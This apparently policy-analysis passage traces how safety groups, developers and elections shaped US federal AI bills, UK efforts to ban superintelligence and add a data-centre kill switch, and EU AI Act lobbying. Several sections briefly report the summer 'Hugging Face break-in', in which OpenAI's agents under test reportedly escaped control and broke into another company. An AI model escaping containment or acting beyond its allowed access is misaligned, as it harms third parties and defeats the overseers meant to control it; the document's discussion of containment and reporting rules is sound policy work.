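The institute also lost the draft's three-year limit on preemption, because the July bill sets no end date. Bullock had worried that Congress might lock in rules written for the risks of 2026, and the July bill makes that more likely for the three subjects it covers.

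After the bill appeared, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives large developers up to a year to publish a framework but does not delay preemption, so California could lose its rules months before the federal ones take effect. Khan had warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan in June, before the bill was introduced.

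### Audits

Fathom probably shaped the bill's system of licensed verifiers. It proposed private verifiers under government licence in its letter for the May 2025 hearing, more than a year before the draft. Obernolte and Trahan both took part in that hearing. The bill uses Fathom's later name for these bodies, independent verification organisations, and follows Fathom's design closely. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests, and it must give up its licence if it loses that independence. Hadfield also helped to develop the scheme, and the public record does not show who brought it to the sponsors, but few other groups were proposing anything so specific.

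Verifiers would apply an odd standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could therefore justify more risk than one that expected it to write advertisements. The regulator would set minimum requirements for assessments, but the verifier would still have to weigh lives saved against lives at risk, a judgement ARI would leave to government.

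Verifiers also get nearly complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The immunity may attract firms to a market that hardly exists, but it weakens one of their reasons to be strict and leaves the loss of a licence as the main threat.

The July bill's rules on compliance audits are weaker than the draft's. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted practice and have "demonstrated competence". Bullock thought these requirements were too vague to guarantee effective audits, though he blamed the state's limited capacity rather than the law's design. The July bill uses almost the same words for its yearly compliance audit and does not require auditors to be licensed. It forbids developers to make payment depend on the result, which helps, but auditors could still be lenient in the hope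 of being hired again the next year.

The July bill partly met his request for consequences. Under the bill, a verifier lists the corrections it recommends, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The government sees the exchange. But the bill does not plainly require the developer to make the corrections. It requires the regulator to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might oblige developers to make them or might apply only to verifiers. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

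### The 72-hour deadline

State laws explain the shorter reporting deadline better than the influence of safety groups does. New York and Illinois already required reports within 72 hours. The July bill's deadline also starts to run at much the same point as the one in New York's law, once a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

The Hugging Face break-in, which became public shortly before the sponsors introduced the bill, is another possible explanation. It may have made them more willing to shorten the deadline, though they could hardly have drafted the whole bill in response. The bill would probably have covered the break-in because, unlike SB 53, it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that agents that escaped a test were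 still under its control.

Much of the remaining text also comes from the states. Bullock noticed that the draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. The July bill still requires developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which is California's exact wording. Encode and the other Californian sponsors therefore influenced the federal bill before they commented on it in Washington.

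Their opponents also shaped the federal bills. In 2025 California's trade associations had asked for exemptions for public information, federal operations and harm that a model did not materially contribute to. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three. If an organisation wins a clause in one state, a federal bill can apparently copy it a year later without the organisation sending anyone to testify.

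### Emergency orders

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

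One clause of the bill makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to respond to the Fable affair in June, when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's model. Bullock had complained that the government improvised legally questionable powers and gave the company no due process. The bill would let a developer see the evidence and get a hearing within weeks. But the sponsors already knew about Fable from the news, so the simpler explanation is that they were responding to the incident itself rather than to Bullock.

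ARI's plan for emergency orders, which it published in August, does not show that ARI shaped this provision. The plan also differs from the bill in an important way, because it would make the government go to court within 72 hours, while the bill allows only constitutional claims against provisional orders.

### What disappeared

The institute had asked for stronger whistleblower protection than the draft offered, and Bullock said that Trahan's office had signalled it might strengthen it. The July bill has no such protection. An employee could report an incident to the government confidentially, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee if it found out. The sponsors may have dropped the section for procedural reasons, since Trahan's office describes the bill as the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft, and employment law usually goes to other committees.

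The July bill also dropped the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI. It creates an under secretary for AI security to run the system but authorises no money for the job. Bullock had argued that Congress should start building federal expertise at once, because an agency can't acquire it in the months after a crisis.

A company with huge spending and almost no revenue would also be exempt from the framework duty, because the duty applies only to developers that exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds. It would still have to report incidents and publish a report on each model it released.

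Trahan's office published praise for the bill from ten people and organisations. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft and credited its drafters with taking feedback seriously. AVERI said the bill reflected much of what "various stakeholders" had asked for. These statements are good signs that the sponsors listened, but Encode and AVERI did not say which changes they had requested, so nobody can trace their influence on particular clauses. A collection of praise also leaves out critics. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favourable.

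### A crowded September

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI models after the Hugging Face break-in that summer. He also wanted a committee to mark up the bill in September. Subramanyam himself connected the change to the break-in, so any organisation claiming credit for the change would have to show that it had asked for it earlier.

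Several members of Congress acted on AI between 13 and 16 September. On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff began an essay by noting the week's "news and warnings" about AI (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Two days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, urged House leaders to act immediately (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The coalition letter that ARI (2026) published went to the Senate that day, and Senator Bernie Sanders had planned his private briefing for the same date.

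Such a cluster suggests a common cause. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the break-in was recent. Senators were already negotiating over a duty of care when the coalition's letter arrived, so the letter cannot have started those talks, which stalled within two weeks. At most, the negotiators learned from it which terms safety groups would accept. One was that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

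### Three proposals in December

By early December, there were three serious proposals in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Schiff had announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

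| Question | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standards? | No binding federal standards | Government | The regulator, by deciding which models to approve |
| Who tests the models? | IVOs | Government staff placed inside the companies | IVOs |
| Can government block a release? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because every release needs approval |
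| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry on standards in the FRONTIER Act needs a qualification, because the July version required the regulator to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. If the revision keeps that section, the government would still set binding rules for what a framework must contain, but not for how safe a model must be.

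The last row shows the biggest change since the summer. In June, getting a bipartisan bill meant accepting three years of broad preemption. In July it meant accepting narrower preemption with no end date. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws, which safety groups had demanded throughout, most recently in the September letter. This change may be why Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, since he had wanted preemption from the start. Hashim and colleagues do not give a reason, and Trahan was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

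Maloy's comments help to explain why some Republicans accept state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy says that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. A Republican can defend state laws on states' rights grounds without agreeing with any safety group about AI. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", which is nearly what Kak told the House in May 2025. Legislators have used that phrase for decades, so the similarity isn't evidence that Jacobs got it from Kak.

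### Where the SAFE AI Act's ideas came from

ARI's August plan is closer to the SAFE AI Act than either rival bill is. Both provide for government standards and government examiners who watch developers from close up, and both treat AI systems that do AI research as a particular concern. Cantwell had also wanted government scientists to run the tests, but at the national laboratories. ARI's plan came out three months before the outline, so it could have influenced it, but the sponsors do not credit ARI. Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts, and says he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text.

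Placing outsiders inside companies was also a popular idea by November, so Beyer and Jacobs could have taken it from several places. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors "one of the most promising suggestions" right after welcoming AI companies' calls for regulation, but he did not say whose suggestion it was. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access.

The draft's most unusual clause goes beyond ARI's plan. CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

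*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had proposed domestic limits of this kind on 5 August. It responded to an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, five state legislators called for a pacing agreement between companies. The idea moved from company staff to forecasters and state legislators before it reached a federal draft, but the public record doesn't show which of them influenced Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy. The paper's proposals are the closest to the federal draft because they were for domestic regulation, while the employees asked for international tools and the state legislators for a voluntary agreement.

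The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have relied on such a rule after OpenAI's agents broke in. If the rule applies even to developers who were not careless, it would avoid the question of what counts as reasonable care, which troubled the Senate talks.

Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three proposals, meaning that it would constrain developers most. Thierer would probably see the same features as drawbacks. Even by Hashim and colleagues' measure, the bill has a serious weakness, because the emergency powers would start almost at once but most other duties would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in February 2027, those duties would start in August 2028.

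### Developers and elections

Developers had been offering Congress their own texts. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. OpenAI's June blueprint would have let a developer release a model if government testers missed their deadline. The December proposals would probably look more like these texts if the companies had been the main influence on them, but all three would let government block a release. Anthropic's principles for legislation, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared at the end of November, too late to have shaped the SAFE AI Act's outline.

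The companies may still have had an indirect effect. Schiff's essay suggests that a senator can more easily support regulation when the largest developers say they want some. The behaviour of the companies' models over the summer also strengthened the case for regulation more than any draft bill could.

The effect of the midterm elections is harder to separate from that of safety groups, because both pushed in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. With a majority, Democrats would have less need to trade preemption for Republican support. That may explain the disappearance of preemption at least as well as the coalition's letter does. Members of both parties also thought the issue could win votes. Trahan argued that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters were asking for, and Nathaniel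 Moran, a Republican representative, told his party to answer voters' worries about AI.

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, to which it was referred on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress acts within weeks, the sponsors of all three proposals will have to reintroduce them, and organisations that lost a clause in 2026 can ask for it again.

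## How do policy organisations work on the British and European parliaments?

In Congress and the American state legislatures, the committee that hears a witness can often rewrite the bill. The British Parliament mostly separates hearing witnesses from amending bills. Its select committees take evidence and publish reports, but they don't amend bills. Bill committees, such as the one that received PauseAI UK's evidence, do, but the government normally has a majority on them and controls most of the House of Commons timetable. An organisation that wants a law therefore has to persuade ministers, or persuade enough members to put pressure on them.

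Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that no such bill had appeared. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed them to a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go.

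Members outside the government can introduce private members' bills, but few get enough debating time to pass. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often use them to raise awareness instead. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading, in March 2025, for an earlier private member's bill that started in the Lords.

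### Evidence and campaigning

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Tony Blair Institute, both London think tanks, mainly submit evidence and advise on drafting. This approach suits organisations whose proposals a minister might adopt, because the work can continue quietly until the government is ready to legislate.

ControlAI campaigns among members instead. It says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since November 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading its campaign there. The group also advises members on amendments and debates. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records Lord Hunt thanking it for its support when he opened a Lords debate on a moratorium.

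The number of supporters depends on what ControlAI asks them to support. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who recognised superintelligence as a security threat and wanted binding rules for the most powerful AI. More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban. They included 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Just over ten MPs backed an earlier amendment on emergency shutdowns. Amendments usually attract fewer names than open letters, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but members who share ControlAI's fears do not necessarily support its remedy.

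### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill's text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes almost the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced.

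This definition avoids the need to measure intelligence, but it depends on how strong the authorities are. A model could legally become a superintelligence because the police had fallen behind, or stop being one because their defences had improved. Developers might also not know whether a system met the definition until they had built it.

The draft deals with that problem by regulating three kinds of "precursor" as well.

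| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers would record who uses it and for what; all suppliers would report suspected offences |
| Skills | Independent hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology | Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Deliberate work on it would be a crime |

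It would be an offence to develop a superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one deliberately. The maximum penalty would be life in prison for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally order the models involved to be destroyed. The same maximum penalties would apply to deliberate work on automated AI research.

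The bill's clauses on skills cover much more than its title suggests. Suppose a British company trains a model to break into computer systems without human direction, so that hospitals can find their weak points before criminals do. The draft counts work designed to materially improve such a skill as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. On a plain reading, the company's engineers could face life imprisonment for this work. Ministers could not solve this with lenient regulations on precautions, because the bill itself creates the offence.

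The government said the bill was not the right approach, but Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law.

### The kill switch

Sobel and ControlAI had earlier tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government did want to pass. Their "kill switch" would have let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That definition is looser than the one in the later bill, but the looseness mattered less because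 the amendment gave ministers an emergency power and did not make it a crime to build anything.

The Commons did not adopt the amendment, and Sobel urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called for such a power in September. The government refused within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted on Slashdot as *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection where the danger comes from abroad, but a weaker one where the model is running in a British data centre, the case the amendment was written for.

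On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) probably refers to the same clause, which it describes as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

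ControlAI can claim that it helped keep AI on the agenda for this bill, but it did not get the clause it asked for. The government's version is closer to PauseAI UK's request for regulators to look for patterns in AI failures. Neither group can make a strong claim that it caused that version, because the Hugging Face break-in in July had given ministers an obvious reason to want such powers.

### Should Britain ban superintelligence?

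Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, and that a mistake could not be undone. Sobel cites the Hugging Face break-in as an early warning. The incident shows that a leading developer lost control of agents it was testing, but it is weaker evidence that a future system could overpower a government.

A ban might also cost less than it seems to. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights that companies could still make billions from narrow AI, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins. He thought regulators could tell narrow systems from general ones partly by their training data, because a general system needs far more varied data (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He conceded that this would "at best" delay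 the problem.

In the Lords debate, one speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could reach it. The precedent is encouraging because it shows that a country can set a limit early and that others may follow. But a 14-day limit is easy to check, whereas experts could disagree about whether a model is a superintelligence even after testing it.

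*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a related objection to the American ban proposed by Senator Sanders. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. ControlAI's draft is open to the same criticism because it restricts hacking skills and automated research, which developers are already working on. Its supporters could answer that a ban has to start before the final step. But they would then be asking Parliament to restrict useful products now, and they should say what would be lost.

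Britain's limited reach is a bigger difficulty. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so most of the work a British ban would prohibit is not happening in Britain. Sobel accepts that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, and wants the government to seek one when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Browne (2026), in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, argues that all governments should be able to agree because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But governments may not all believe this, and a government that expects to control its own system, or suspects its rivals of cheating, has a reason to carry on. The ban's value to Britain is therefore mostly diplomatic, and it depends on whether other countries can check that everyone is complying.

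### What witnesses asked for and what committees recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions before publishing its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September. The table compares four witnesses' views with the recommendations the committee announced in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

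| Witness | What the witness favoured | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace Institute | Filling the gaps in rules on developing and selling AI; learning from industries that must prove a product safe first | Duties at every stage from design to use, and prior approval for some high-risk systems |
| Sarah Kiden, Responsible AI UK | Better skills for existing regulators | A single AI regulator that can punish wrongdoing |
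| Ethan Mollick, University of Pennsylvania | Fast rules in response to harms as they appear | A law that sorts AI by risk in advance, and a regulator that monitors harm |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | A ban on developing superintelligence | Bans on some uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights |

Birtwistle came closest to getting what he wanted. In October 2025 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain regulated AI "only incidentally and not well" (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He also criticised tools that try to infer people's emotions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee later recommended banning emotion inference. His testimony may have prompted this, but the idea could also have come from the European Union, which already bans such tools in workplaces and schools,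 or from the committee's special adviser, the law professor Karen Yeung.

Mollick and Yampolskiy disagreed about superintelligence but agreed that the public could not rely on technology companies to regulate themselves. Mollick's reason was that even a well-meaning company could not write rules for effects it had not foreseen, and he said the people behind ChatGPT had no idea that it would disrupt education. When asked to rate their concern about superintelligence out of ten, Mollick said four or five and Yampolskiy said 11. Mollick added that his lower figure should not stop members from listening to people who were more worried.

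Sobel was chairing the committee by the time it published its report, six days after he introduced his bill. Yet neither the report's summary nor its announcement calls for a ban on superintelligence. A committee's report has to satisfy members of several parties, and this inquiry was mostly about present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The committee had also heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta. The government's reply was due by mid-November.

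In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on frontier models. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British rules, including no independent verification of safety claims, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. The AI Security Institute can test models only if developers agree. The report almost explicitly rejects self-specification, saying that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

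The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for a national system of AI incident reporting in 2024, early enough to have influenced the committee on that point. But three American states had passed laws requiring such reports by November 2026, and the committee could have taken the idea from them. The committee also asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention during Britain's G20 presidency, which is close to what ControlAI's letter had requested two months earlier. ControlAI's bill cannot pass, but an official inquiry into its main demand is still a useful result for the campaign.

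### Lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

In the European Union, normally only the European Commission can propose laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each agree their own version and negotiate a final text, mostly in private. Organisations therefore try to reach the Commission before it publishes a draft, and then have to press members of the Parliament and 27 governments.

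The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set no specific duties for general-purpose models. It regulated AI mainly by use, and treated uses such as hiring as high-risk. When legislators considered covering general-purpose models, OpenAI argued that these models were not high-risk in themselves. The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups wanted the original developer to have duties, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot fix the model's faults.

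The Parliament added such duties to its version in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, after lobbying by the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The December compromise imposed binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful models, but the Act does not class the models themselves as high-risk. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably did more than any organisation to get these models covered by the law.

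The details went into a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers and civil society groups, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Birtwistle told the British committee that almost all the major AI companies had signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

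An early draft of the code required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider, and civil society groups objected. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess, which include cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the same four. AI safety groups had more reason to be pleased with this list than groups that work on present harms.

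In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies signed a letter asking for a two-year pause to the Act, covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules but left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. It probably treated the two differently because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas the code for general-purpose models was ready. The letter doesn't explain the difference, since the companies had asked for both delays.
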